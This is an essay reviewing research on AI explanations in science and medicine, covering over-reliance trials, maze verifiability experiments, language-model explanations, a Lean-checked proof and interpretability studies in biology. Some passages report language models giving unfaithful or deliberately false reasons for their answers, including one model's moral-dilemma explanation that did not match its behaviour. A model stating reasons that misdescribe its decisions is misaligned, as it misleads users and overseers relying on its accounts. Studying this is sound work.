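Research scientists differ from these clinicians in ways that could either reduce or increase over-reliance. The intensive-care doctors spent less than a minute and a half on each patient. A chemist choosing compounds to synthesise may have weeks, as well as access to the model and a computer to test it on. The extra time should make it easier to catch faults in an explanation that careful reading would reveal.

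However, the clinicians could often answer without the model. Participants in the trial by Jabbour and colleagues were right 73% of the time unaided, while the chemists who judged solubility did no better than guessing. Scientists often use a model because they cannot predict the answer, and in those cases they have no answer of their own to compare with a wrong output. Similarly, the doctors from outside radiology who benefited from the marks on X-rays might have been the easiest to mislead if the advice had been wrong.

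Expertise had no consistent effect in these trials. The skin clinicians with more experience of the imaging technique gained slightly more accuracy from the explanations, with a correlation of 0.2. In intensive care, doctors' years of experience had little or no relation to how closely they followed the AI. Senior scientists therefore can't assume that experience alone will protect them against a persuasive explanation.

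The decisions also differ. A doctor accepts or rejects a diagnosis for one patient, while a biologist may decide once to rely on a model and then apply it to 100,000 DNA sequences without looking at each output. The rates of over-reliance from clinical trials therefore do not apply to the biologist's decision. The biased models come closest to the biologist's situation because the fault was in the model rather than in a single prediction. Intensive-care prescribing resembles research in another way, because no one could look up the right answer.

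None of the trials asked experts to draw a conclusion about nature from an explanation, such as that a highlighted gene causes a disease. A wrong conclusion of this kind can stand until someone does the laboratory experiment, whereas a patient's later tests may reveal a wrong diagnosis. The persuasive effect of merely seeing an explanation could therefore do more damage when the explanation is the finding than when it accompanies a prediction that someone will check.

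## Explanations that let the user check the answer

A clinician who sees a heatmap still has to work out whether the model's diagnosis is right. Fok and Weld (*In Search of Verifiability*, 2023) argue that this is why explanations rarely improve decisions. They propose that an explanation helps someone decide only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer.

### A path through a maze

In their main example, an AI system has to decide whether a maze has an open path from the entrance to the exit. It answers "yes" and draws a path. A person who sees only the "yes" has to accept it blindly or solve the maze. If the person also sees the path, they can trace it in a few seconds, and they need to solve the maze only if the path crosses a wall.

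This kind of checking can produce complementary performance even when the AI is less accurate than the person. Suppose the AI is right on a share $a$ of the mazes, and the person, working alone, is right on a share $h$. The person accepts every right answer, catches a share $c$ of the wrong ones, and solves those mazes as reliably as any others. Together they are right on a share

$$a+(1-a)\,c\,h$$

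of the mazes. If the AI is right 60% of the time, the person is right 80% of the time, and the person catches every error, they reach 92%. If the person catches only half of the errors, they reach 76%, and the person would have done better alone. The check doesn't have to be perfect, but in this example it has to expose more than 62.5% of the errors.

Fok and Weld compare the path through a maze to a certificate in computer science. One well-known problem is to decide whether three colours are enough to colour the points of a network so that no two linked points match. Finding a colouring probably takes time that grows exponentially with the size of the network, but checking a proposed colouring (the certificate) takes only one look at each link. Some checks can prove that a solution exists but not that there is none. A path that crosses a wall proves that the AI made a mistake, but not that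 the maze has no way out.

A small change to the question can make the same explanation much less useful. If the user needs to know which of three exits is nearest, a path to the AI's choice helps little. Fok and Weld expect that drawing the shortest path to each exit would solve this. The user could then compare the three lengths, but could not easily confirm that each path is the shortest to its exit.

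The format of an explanation doesn't determine whether the user can check the answer. A highlighted sentence from a trusted encyclopedia can settle where Einstein was born, but highlighted praise in a film review can't settle whether the review is positive, because the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible. This highlighting may be perfectly faithful to the model and still not help the user check the answer. An unfaithful explanation can help, as when someone guesses an answer by intuition and then finds a sound argument for it. Fok and Weld conclude that faithfulness matters less than verifiability for a single isolated decision.

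### How well the evidence supports the thesis

Fok and Weld support their thesis with a table of 29 results from earlier experiments.

| | Complementary performance | Unclear | No complementary performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation allows verification | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Explanation does not allow verification | 0 | 3 | 21 |

In the three unclear cases, people also reached complementary performance when they saw only the AI's answers and its confidence.

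The pattern is very neat, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations allow verification when the results were already public, so the results may have influenced their labels. Some of the labels are debatable. They count written arguments for the answers to trivia questions as verifiable, but not those for logic questions, which a patient reader can often check line by line. It would be a fairer test to have people who had not seen the results sort the explanations. The five successes also all come from mazes, trivia and multiple-choice questions, so the table provides little evidence about scientific predictions.

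Fok and Weld also mention two studies in which explanations led to complementary performance by exposing glaring errors. Their table omits one and lists the other as unclear. They think such successes are rare because a model often makes a mistake for a reason that looks sensible. A model can also be right for a bad reason, and a user who spots it may reject a correct answer.

Fok and Weld's thesis covers only single decisions. They say that explanations of a model's process may still be useful for finding faults in the model or learning something new from it. For example, the maps from the COVID-19 models could not confirm that any one patient had the disease, but they led researchers to the letters on the X-rays. A scientist deciding whether to adopt a model and a scientist checking one of its outputs may therefore need different explanations.

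### When people bother to check

People may not use an explanation even when it would let them check the answer. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people tend to accept an AI's answer, which takes no effort, when checking it or solving the problem themselves would take more effort than being right seems worth. On this account, an explanation reduces over-reliance if it makes checking much easier.

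Five experiments with 731 online participants tested the idea. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI chose the right one 80% of the time, about as often as people did alone. When the AI was wrong, the path it gave went through a wall.

| What the researchers changed | Effect on over-reliance |
|---|---|
| Medium mazes (25 × 25 squares) instead of easy ones (10 × 10), with no explanation | Rose |
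| Highlighted path added to the AI's answer | Fell in hard mazes (50 × 50), with no clear change in easy or medium ones |
| Written directions ("left, up, right") instead of a highlighted path | Rose in medium and hard mazes |
| Part of the path beyond the wall shown in blue, in hard mazes | Fell to zero among 15 participants |
| Payment of $0.50 instead of $0.01 for each correct answer, in hard mazes | Fell |

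In the fifth experiment, participants could give up part of a 100-credit reward to get an explanation. They gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted path in a medium maze than in an easy one, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for written directions.

These results suggest that verifiability alone is not always enough to reduce over-reliance. The highlighted path allowed the same check in every maze, but it clearly reduced over-reliance only in the largest ones, where it saved the most work. Vasconcelos and colleagues had expected it to help in medium mazes too. The estimate for those mazes was in the expected direction, but its margin of error included zero.

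Vasconcelos and colleagues also use their account to explain why explanations failed in earlier experiments, suggesting for instance that judging the tone of a review was too easy for an explanation to save any work. This is plausible, but such reasons can nearly always be found after the fact. The maze experiments are better evidence because the researchers varied the effort and the reward themselves. However, the explanations in those experiments were ideal, since they showed an open path for every right answer and a broken one for every wrong answer. A heatmap on an X-ray gives no such clear sign of whether the answer is right.

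A chemist about to spend months on a compound has much more reason to check a prediction than someone earning 50 cents for solving a maze. But motivation helps only if the explanation makes checking possible. The chemists who judged solubility could not have learned from their explanations whether a compound would dissolve, however long they studied them.

### Deciding before seeing the model's answer

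Designers can make answers harder to accept without thought, rather than making explanations easier to check. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three ways of doing this with 199 online participants. Each participant looked at photographs of meals, picked out the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. One design asked people to decide first, then showed them the AI's answer and explanation and let them change their decision. Another made them wait 30 seconds for the AI's answer, and a third showed it only if they asked.

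| | No AI | AI's answer and explanation shown at once | The three designs combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |

Over-reliance fell by 16 percentage points, but overall accuracy hardly changed. The AI was right on three-quarters of the questions, and the figures imply that people's accuracy on those fell from about 72% to 67%. People became more sceptical of the AI's right answers as well as its wrong ones. The three designs gave similar results, so the experiment does not show that deciding first works better than just waiting.

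Participants also rated the system as more complex with these designs (2.95 against 2.64 on a scale from 1 to 5). The drop in how much they wanted to use it was not statistically significant overall, but it was significant among people who enjoy effortful thinking (3.44 against 3.75), even though their over-reliance fell from 77% to 57%. Many scientists probably belong to this group, so a laboratory that asked its staff which version they preferred might drop the one that helped them most.

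Deciding first also gives the scientist an answer that the model has not influenced, which makes later agreement with the model more informative. But people may become attached to their first answer. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied this in quiz tournaments with 23 experienced players. Each team agreed on an answer, saw answers, confidence scores and explanations from two AI systems, and then gave a final answer. The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%. Someone who always knew which of the two AI systems to believe would have scored 77.6%.

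The teams usually changed their minds when their first answer was wrong and an AI had the right one, failing to adopt the right answer only 3.9% of the time. But if another AI agreed with their wrong answer, that figure rose to 64.5%. A scientist who asks two models for a second opinion faces the same risk, especially if the models learned from similar data and tend to make the same mistakes.

### Written explanations from language models

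Scientists now often receive explanations as prose, for example when they ask a language model which statistical test to use or what is known about a gene. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of such explanations on 308 US adults. Each person answered eight factual questions with help from a fictional AI system that was right on half of them. Its answers came with a one-paragraph explanation, links to three real sources, both or neither. The last row of the table averages people's accuracy over the questions the AI got right and those it got wrong.

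| | Answer only | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted right answers | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Accepted wrong answers | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| Correct final answers | 44.5% | 47.7% | 52.6% | 51.5% |

Participants accepted wrong answers so readily because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong. Explanations made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. Sources made them accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, as one would expect, since sources let people check the answers.

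Sources alone gave the highest accuracy here because the system was wrong so often. At the same acceptance rates, adding an explanation to the sources would give higher accuracy if the system were right more than about 57% of the time. Most scientists use models that do better than that on factual questions, so they would get more answers right with both, but they would catch fewer of the model's errors than with sources alone.

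Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source. The cost-benefit account would predict this, because opening a source was associated with spending about twice as long on a question (2.11 minutes against 1.08). When the AI was wrong, people who opened a source were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who did not. Some of this difference may be because more careful people open more sources. The links in this experiment were also real and relevant, whereas language models sometimes cite sources that do not exist or do not support the claim.

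Readers can also check whether an explanation contradicts itself. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which makes the share about half. People still accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones. Only three questions had contradictory explanations, and the researchers did not assign the contradictions at random.

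Experts can also respond to the wrong features of an explanation. Gor and colleagues measured 57 features of the explanations in the quiz tournaments. Good understanding of the question and coherent reasoning, as rated by a language model, were among the best predictors of whether the AI was right. Players' choices depended more on surface features, such as whether the explanation contained quotations. Whether the explanation tied the answer to evidence was a good predictor of both the AI's accuracy and players' choices. When an explanation cited specific clues from the question, players gave up wrong answers 12% more often. The study was observational, so the AI systems may have cited clues more often when the question was easy for them.

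Comparing several explanations may make a bad one easier to notice. In *Why Would You Suggest That?*, Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024) had 99 people judge news headlines written by older language models. The researchers had sometimes told the models to give false reasons for their choice. People who rated the responses one at a time trusted those with false reasons about as much as the others. When they ranked responses side by side, they placed the ones with false reasons lower. There is no correct headline, so the study measured stated trust, not whether people made better decisions.

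### Do a model's stated reasons describe its reasoning?

A written explanation may give reasons to believe an answer without describing how the model reached it. Users often miss this distinction. Kim and colleagues observed 16 people using ChatGPT, and nine thought its explanations at least partly described how it had reached its answers. Three others, who all knew language models well, firmly rejected that idea.

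Whether an explanation reflects how the model reached its answer hardly matters to a physicist checking a derivation, because each line is right or wrong however the model found it. It does matter if the physicist wants to use the explanation to predict how the model will behave on other problems. Kim and colleagues cite several studies that found models' stated reasoning was often unfaithful, and others in which models could easily produce reasons for incorrect information.

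Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, object that earlier tests mostly looked for failures, for instance by manipulating the question to trip the model up, and that these failures become rarer as models improve. They measured how much an explanation helps an observer predict the model's other answers. In one task, a language model reads a short description of a patient, decides whether the patient has heart disease and explains why. An observer then predicts what the model will decide about a real patient who differs in one or two details, such as age. If $A_0$ is the observer's accuracy without the explanation and $A_1$ the accuracy with it, the score is

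$$\frac{A_1-A_0}{1-A_0}$$

An observer who improves from 70% to 79% has made up 9 of the 30 missing points, so the score is 30%.

Across 18 language models and 7,000 pairs of questions about health, business and ethics, the explanations scored between 11% and 37%, equivalent to a gain of 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points in accuracy. A model's own explanation also helped more than one from a different model that gave the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. Models therefore seem to have some information about their own decisions that an outsider lacks.

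Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five observers made the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve, citing a principle against taking active measures, but when the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. On average, these explanations are evidence about how a model will behave on similar cases, but a reader can't tell from a single explanation whether it is misleading.

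The observers in this study were other language models, so people might learn more or less from the same text. An explanation can score well on the test by predicting the model's behaviour without describing its mechanism, as Li and colleagues showed with small networks. Even an observer who correctly predicts that a model will answer "heart disease" still doesn't know whether the patient has it.

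### A proof that a computer has checked

In mathematics, people can sometimes be confident in an AI's answer without knowing anything about its reasoning. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers from 1859, which he had found with Anthropic's AI model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines long, far too long for anyone to read in a day. It is written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every logical step. A joint statement published the next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), expresses full confidence in the proof on the basis of four checks:

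1. The statement in Lean really is the Riemann hypothesis. Experts had carefully vetted it, and it was already part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had reported a formal statement of the hypothesis the year before, so nobody had to write one to suit the proof.
2. The code compiles without errors, as dozens of people confirmed on their own computers.
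3. The theorem at the end of the code is exactly the statement in Mathlib. Two independent tools compared them.
4. The proof itself is valid. Several checking programs accepted it, including some that outside contributors had written in other programming languages.

Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the main theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms and that one independently written checker accepted the full proof in less than 28 minutes. Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, a programming tool from the company that made Claude. Anyone can run the same checkers without Claude Code, so readers don't have to trust the tool to verify the result.

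Like the path through the maze, the proof was very hard to find but is routine to check. A faithful account of how Claude found it would add almost nothing to anyone's confidence that the theorem is true. The check could confirm the hypothesis but not refute it, since a faulty proof would not have shown that the hypothesis is false. People still have to judge whether the formal statement means what mathematicians intend, because no checker can do that. The check supports confidence only in this theorem, so someone would have to check any other proof Claude produces.

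### A prediction that only an experiment can check

Suppose a model predicts that a new compound will damage liver cells, and its explanation is that the compound contains a group of atoms found in other toxic compounds. A chemist can confirm that the group is there, look up the papers the model cites, and check that the argument doesn't contradict itself. The prediction could still be wrong even if the explanation passes all of these checks, because the answer depends on what living cells do with this particular compound. The group might be harmless in its new position, or the liver might break the compound down before it does any damage.

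These checks are still worth making, since an invented citation or a missing group is a good reason to doubt the explanation. But a chemist who finds nothing wrong has checked only the argument. To check the toxicity, someone has to expose cells to the compound, and the result will be the same whether or not the model gave a reason.

Often the chemist has to act before that experiment. With 100 candidate compounds and money to test ten, the chemist must use unverified predictions to choose which ten to test. The usual definition of over-reliance doesn't help with that choice, because it depends on whether the advice turns out to be correct. Fok and Weld illustrate the problem with two loan applicants with identical applications. An AI gives the same advice about both, and later one repays the loan and the other doesn't. By the usual definition, following the advice was appropriate for one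 applicant and over-reliance for the other, although the lender had no way to tell them apart.

Fok and Weld suggest judging the person's strategy instead. Relying on the AI is appropriate if, given what the person knew, the AI was more likely to be right than they were. By that standard, the chemist can reasonably follow a model whose predictions they cannot verify, but they need to know how often it has been right about similar compounds.

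## From what a model uses to how nature works

A chemist who learns that a model predicts liver damage because a compound contains a certain group of atoms may start to believe that the group damages livers. That belief is about nature rather than the model, and the chemist can still hold it after the model is no longer used. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that even a perfectly accurate model and a perfectly accurate explanation of it are not enough to justify such a belief.

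### What the two checks leave out

Oh and Jin write the inference as a chain:

$$f \leftarrow h^{*} \leftarrow g^{*}$$

Here $f$ is the true relationship in nature, $h^{*}$ is the trained model and $g^{*}$ is the explanation. Each arrow means "approximates". Scientists check the first arrow by comparing the model's predictions with real outcomes (reliability), and the second by comparing the explanation with the model (faithfulness). A claim about nature usually concerns the structure of the phenomenon, meaning what causes the outcome and what would change it. Neither check uses information about that structure, so better scores on both don't show whether the model works the way nature does.

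Their appendix illustrates this with three cases. The COVID-19 networks that relied on letters in X-rays are the easiest case, because testing them at another hospital exposed the fault.

The second case is a shortcut that works everywhere anyone can test. Suppose sick patients always lie in one position for an X-ray and healthy patients in another. A model that uses signs of the disease and a model that uses the position would then give identical predictions. Testing at more hospitals would expose the shortcut, as it did for COVID-19, only if the link between disease and position broke at one of them. An X-ray of a sick patient in the healthy patients' position would distinguish the models, but there won't be one unless someone arranges it. Researchers could edit an image or find a ward that positions everyone the same way. Either requires knowledge about the disease or the ward that the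 model and its explanation don't provide.

In the third case, the model uses no shortcut and is right about every possible input. A small invented example shows why the gap remains. A cell glows when exactly one of two chemicals, A and B, is present. It could do this in two ways:

- In design 1, one detector responds to A without B and another to B without A. The cell glows if either responds.
- In design 2, one detector responds to at least one chemical and another to both together. The cell glows if the first responds and the second does not.

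| Chemicals present | Intact cell, either design | Design 1 without its "A without B" detector | Design 2 without its "both" detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Dark | Dark | Dark |
| A only | Glows | Dark | Glows |
| B only | Glows | Glows | Glows |
| Both | Dark | Dark | Glows |

A neural network could predict the intact cell's behavior perfectly with either design. If the cell uses design 1 but the network uses design 2, a faithful explanation of the network will describe a part that responds to both chemicals together. A biologist who takes this as a finding about the cell may spend a year looking for a molecule that doesn't exist. Observing intact cells can't show which design the cell uses, but removing a detector from the living cell would.

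If the network happens to share the cell's design, the biologist's belief will be true. Oh and Jin say it will be true by luck, because the biologist would have had the same test results and an equally faithful explanation if the designs had differed.

Scientists can design a model to represent only realistic mechanisms. Oh and Jin accept that a faithful explanation of such a model may describe nature correctly, but the scientists supplied that structure themselves. The restriction also applies only down to the level of detail they specified, so a model forced to pass through the right steps may still carry out each step differently from the cell it models.

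A scientist can still treat a faithful explanation as evidence for a mechanism, and update by Bayes' rule, if they have reason to think that models trained on such data often pick up the real one. But that reason is a belief about how models relate to nature, and it has to come from other cases where someone checked whether the model had picked up the real mechanism.

### Many models that predict equally well

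In practice, scientists can find many models that predict almost equally well but imply different accounts of which inputs matter. In *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001), the statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. His example is a regression that may use only five of 30 inputs. There are 142,506 ways to choose the five, and many of the resulting equations usually predict almost as well as the best one.

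Several models can do equally well on the training data and the usual test. This happens partly because inputs overlap, so that one can stand in for another, and partly because a large neural network has far more adjustable numbers than the data can determine. Which model the scientist gets then depends on something irrelevant, such as the random numbers that training started from. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call this underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. Their networks for detecting eye disease, which differed only in those starting numbers, did about equally well on ordinary test images but varied more on photographs from a type of camera absent from training.

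To measure how much the explanations vary, one first has to decide which models count as equally good. A common choice is every model whose error is within a small margin $\varepsilon$ of the best:

$$\mathcal{R}_{\varepsilon}=\{h:\ \text{error}(h)\le\text{error}(h_{\text{best}})+\varepsilon\}$$

Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2019), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, propose finding the lowest and highest reliance on each input among these models. They shuffle an input's values between cases and measure reliance by how much the model's error grows.

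A simple calculation shows how wide the range can be. Suppose a compound's toxicity equals its fat solubility plus random variation, each with a variance of 1. The compound's number of carbon atoms, put on the same scale, has no effect of its own but has a correlation of $\rho$ with fat solubility. A model that gives fat solubility a weight of $w$ and the carbon count a weight of $1-w$ has an average squared error of

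$$1+2(1-\rho)(1-w)^2$$

The best model has $w=1$ and an error of 1. The table shows which other weights keep the error within 1% of that.

| Correlation between the two inputs | Weights on fat solubility within 1% of the best error |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.90 to 1.10 |
| 0.95 | 0.68 to 1.32 |
| 0.99 | 0.29 to 1.71 |
| 0.999 | −1.24 to 3.24 |

When carbon count and fat solubility have a correlation of 0.99, a good model may give most of the weight to carbon count, which has no effect. At 0.999, some good models even give fat solubility a protective weight. A faithful explanation of any of these models would report its weights correctly.

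If the whole range lies well above zero, every good model of this kind relies on the input, which a single explanation can't show. But the input may still not be a cause. If nobody had measured fat solubility, every good model would have relied on the carbon count instead.

Since no one can search every possible neural network, a laboratory can instead train a few dozen with different random starts, training samples and designs, and keep those within the margin. It can then run the same explanation method on each and report the lowest and highest scores and how often the sign changes. This probably understates the range because it samples only the models that training tends to produce, but it would have revealed the disagreement among Li and colleagues' bracket-sorting networks.

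### Understanding from a model that nobody understands

Sullivan (2022), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, argues that scientists can learn about a phenomenon from a model whose workings they don't know. On this view, the main obstacle is "link uncertainty", a lack of independent evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon. Sullivan contrasts two image classifiers. One recognises melanoma, and medical research had long linked the appearance of moles to disease. The other guesses people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces. Its developers suggested that hormones before birth shape the face, but without separate evidence for that, the model could be relying on grooming or pose.

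Räz and Beisbart (2024) reply in *The Importance of Understanding Deep Learning* that Sullivan's claim depends on what "understanding" means. In a weak sense, it means being familiar with a subject and knowing how its parts are connected, even if only by probabilities. A model can provide that, but Sullivan's claim is then modest. In a stronger sense, understanding means being able to explain why the phenomenon occurs, and they argue that a scientist can't gain that ability from a network without understanding the network.

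AlphaFold 2, which predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, illustrates how much a good prediction can differ from an explanation. Beisbart (2026), in *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*, notes that it has predicted more than 200 million structures, and that comparisons with data have found a high fraction of them highly accurate. A biologist is therefore justified in believing its next prediction, but this accuracy doesn't settle whether AlphaFold 2 also helps anyone understand how proteins fold.

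Sullivan is right that independent evidence about the target matters more than access to the model's inner workings. But in the melanoma example, doctors supplied that evidence, so the classifier added little understanding of the disease. The understanding of the model that Räz and Beisbart ask for would not be enough either. A biologist could understand every part of the network in the glowing-cell example and still not know which design the cell uses.

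All of these philosophers can accept a smaller role for explanations, as a source of hypotheses. Oh and Jin distinguish a "how-actually" claim, which identifies the real mechanism, from a "how-possibly" claim, which describes one that might be real. They say a reliable model and a faithful explanation can contribute to a how-possibly claim, provided that the claim also fits existing theory, agrees with evidence from better-understood systems or can be tested. This requirement is easy to meet, since a laboratory can test almost any highlighted feature. An explanation is useful as a source of hypotheses only if the features it highlights turn out to be real more often than those the laboratory would have tested without it.

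Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, warn that scientists may not notice when they have only a hypothesis. They describe three illusions: scientists may overestimate how deeply they understand a phenomenon, believe they are exploring every testable hypothesis when they are exploring only those that suit AI tools, or assume the tools have no standpoint. The second illusion applies directly to feature attributions, which can highlight only inputs that somebody chose to measure.

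Their paper is an argument based on earlier research in psychology and other fields, so it doesn't show how common these illusions are among scientists who use AI. The data scientists in Kaur and colleagues' study felt they understood the graphs but missed most of the planted problems, which fits the first illusion.

### From highlighted atoms to a new class of antibiotics

In *Discovery of a structural class of antibiotics with explainable deep learning*, Wong, Zheng and colleagues (2024) went further and tested what their explanations suggested. They first tested tens of thousands of compounds on *Staphylococcus aureus*, a bacterium that causes skin and blood infections, and on human cells. They then used the results to train neural networks to predict whether a compound will stop the bacterium and whether it will harm human cells.

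| Stage | Number of compounds |
|---|---|
| Tested in the laboratory to train the networks | 39,312 |
| Of these, stopped the bacterium growing | 512 |
| Scored by the trained networks | 12,076,365 |
| Selected and tested in the laboratory | 283 |
| Singled out as promising, from the same structural class | 2 |

To explain the networks' scores, a search program took the compounds predicted to be effective and safe and removed their atoms a few at a time, looking for a small piece that would still score highly by itself. Compounds that shared such a piece formed a possible structural class. When Wong and colleagues tested the 283 compounds, those that worked were more common in these classes. One class worked against MRSA, a form of *S. aureus* that resists common antibiotics, and against another resistant group of bacteria. In mice with MRSA infections of the skin or thigh, it cut the number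 of bacteria about tenfold.

The laboratory work is evidence that new compounds containing this piece tend to kill the bacterium, which the explanation could not show. To study how the compounds kill it, Wong and colleagues ran separate experiments, which indicated that the compounds disrupt a chemical gradient across the bacterium's membrane. The networks had learned only from molecular structures and test results, so no explanation of them could have revealed this mechanism.

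*Artificial intelligence for antimicrobial resistance*, a review, calls this method a significant advance over "black-box" discoveries such as halicin, an antibiotic that an earlier neural network found without explaining its choice. But halicin also works, so a laboratory can find an antibiotic without an explanation. The explanations added a guess about which part of the molecule mattered, and therefore which related compounds to try next. The best way to measure their value would be to take compounds with equal predicted scores, choose half using the explanations and half at random, and count how many in each half kill the bacterium.

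### Features inside models of cells and DNA

Biologists have recently begun to look for hypotheses inside models. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second neural network that rewrites the first one's internal numbers as a combination of a few patterns, called features, from a large learned dictionary. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (Kendiukhov, 2026) applied this tool to Geneformer, a model trained on gene activity in about 30 million cells. Each of Geneformer's 18 layers represents a gene as 1,152 numbers, which the autoencoder rewrote using up to 32 of 4,608 features.

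Across all the layers, 52.4% of the 82,525 working features matched something in databases of known biology, such as the genes involved in cell division. Kendiukhov then switched off 50 well-matched features, one at a time. This typically affected the model's output 2.36 times as much for genes in the feature's own group as for other genes, so many of these features did what their labels suggested. A related study, *Causal circuit tracing reveals distinct computational architectures in single-cell foundation models*, warns that features chosen for their labels make a model look more interpretable than it is, and recommends also reporting results for randomly chosen features.

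Kendiukhov tested whether the features reflected how genes control each other, using existing data from experiments with CRISPRi, a technique that turns down a chosen gene in living cells. Kendiukhov ran data from cells with one gene turned down through Geneformer and recorded which features changed. At least one feature changed for 92 of 100 genes. But of the 48 genes that code for transcription factors, only three changed features that matched the genes they are known to control. After retraining the autoencoder on cells from more tissues, Kendiukhov found five such genes, none of them among the original three.

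Kendiukhov concludes that Geneformer has learned which genes tend to be active together but very little about which genes control which. The data don't fully establish this. There were only 20 cells for each gene, an average of 2.54 features responded, and the database of known targets is incomplete, so the test could easily have missed real matches. The study does show that a feature can carry a familiar biological label, and do what the label suggests inside the model, without giving good evidence about how genes are controlled in the cell.

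In *Positional interpretation of cis-regulatory code and nucleosome organization with deep learning models* (2026), McAnany, Weilert and colleagues got further by altering DNA and checking the result. Their models predict a laboratory measurement at every position along a stretch of DNA. Standard attribution gives each DNA letter one score for its effect on the whole stretch. Their method, PISA, calculates a separate Shapley value for each letter's effect on each position, so it can reveal effects that cancel out in the total.

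In a model of fruit-fly embryos, PISA showed that repeats of the letters C and A lower the predicted accessibility of DNA over about 50 letters and raise it slightly on either side. The ordinary score was close to zero. When McAnany and colleagues replaced 712 of these repeats on the computer, the predicted dip flattened out while the total barely changed. This confirmed how the model responds to the repeats, but didn't test whether they have the same effect in a fly. Earlier research found that such repeats help transcription factors bind, which gives some independent reason to take the pattern seriously.

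Other patterns came from the measuring technique. The enzymes that cut DNA in these experiments prefer certain letters, and the models had learned those preferences along with the biology. The preferences appeared as a diagonal band in PISA's maps because they affect only the position where the enzyme cuts. For a technique that locates nucleosomes, the protein spools that DNA winds around, McAnany and colleagues modelled this bias separately and trained a new model on what remained. They used the new model to find short DNA sequences that position nucleosomes, then designed DNA that should arrange them differently. Experiments confirmed some of the designs. Changing the DNA and observing the nucleosomes directly tests how DNA affects their positions. They present the designs as a proof of principle, so the results don't confirm every pattern the model learned.

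### Surprises that are still unresolved

Work on Alzheimer's disease by the company Goodfire is at an earlier stage. *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* examines Pleiades, a model that detects the disease from fragments of DNA in the blood. The researchers expected the model to rely mostly on methylation, a chemical marking on DNA that previous research had linked to Alzheimer's. Instead, the nine features most responsible for its diagnoses all tracked fragment length.

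The researchers then built a much simpler classifier from fragment lengths, using data from 81 people, and tested it on 25 people from another study. Its AUC was 0.78, compared with 0.55 for a similar classifier based on methylation. With so few people, the 95% confidence intervals were wide and overlapped (0.56 to 0.95 and 0.29 to 0.79), so fragment length may not be the better signal. The fragment-length classifier did no better than chance at detecting Parkinson's disease (AUC 0.51), which suggests that it isn't simply responding to any brain damage.

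Fragment length could reflect how cells die in Alzheimer's disease or how clinics collected or stored the blood. Goodfire acknowledges that a confounder may explain the result. The second study reduces this concern because its samples were handled differently, but the same kind of confounder could be present in both. Researchers could test for this by splitting blood samples from the same patients, handling the portions differently and measuring how much the fragment lengths change. They would still need experiments on cells to connect the lengths to the disease.

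Sometimes a surprising finding comes from a fault in the data. *Decode-gLM* reports that one feature inside a model of DNA responded to a control sequence from a virus, although the developers had excluded viral genomes from the training data. The paper traces this response to contamination in the reference databases, so it isn't evidence that the model worked out viral biology from other organisms.

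A feature can also be real but less general than it first appears. The developers of Evo 2, another DNA model, reported a feature that marks prophages, viruses that have inserted themselves into a bacterium's DNA. In a separate test, *LAMBDA* found that the feature marked prophages cleanly in some genomes, but in others its signal was noisy or it responded to other DNA. As a detector, it scored 0.636 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, while a classifier trained on Evo 2's internal numbers scored 0.680.

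### Testing a surprising explanation

When an explanation highlights an unexpected feature, there are at least three possibilities: the explanation may misdescribe the model, the model may be using a shortcut, or the feature may play a real part in the phenomenon. Scientists usually start by judging which seems most plausible. If they guess wrong, they may train the model to ignore a real effect, or publish as a discovery something that only reflects how a clinic stores blood.

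Suppose a biologist starts with a 40% chance that the explanation is wrong, 45% that the model uses a shortcut and 15% that the feature is real. Three tests follow, each with a favourable result:

1. The explanation passes a test of faithfulness. Assume that a wrong explanation passes 20% of the time and a correct one 90%.
2. The feature predicts the outcome in data that another laboratory collected differently. Assume a 90% chance of this if the feature is real and 30% otherwise.
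3. The biologist changes the feature in living cells and the outcome changes as predicted. Assume an 80% chance if the feature is real and 5% otherwise.

| | Explanation is wrong | Model uses a shortcut | Feature is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 40% | 45% | 15% |
| After the faithfulness test | 13% | 65% | 22% |
| After the independent data | 9% | 46% | 46% |
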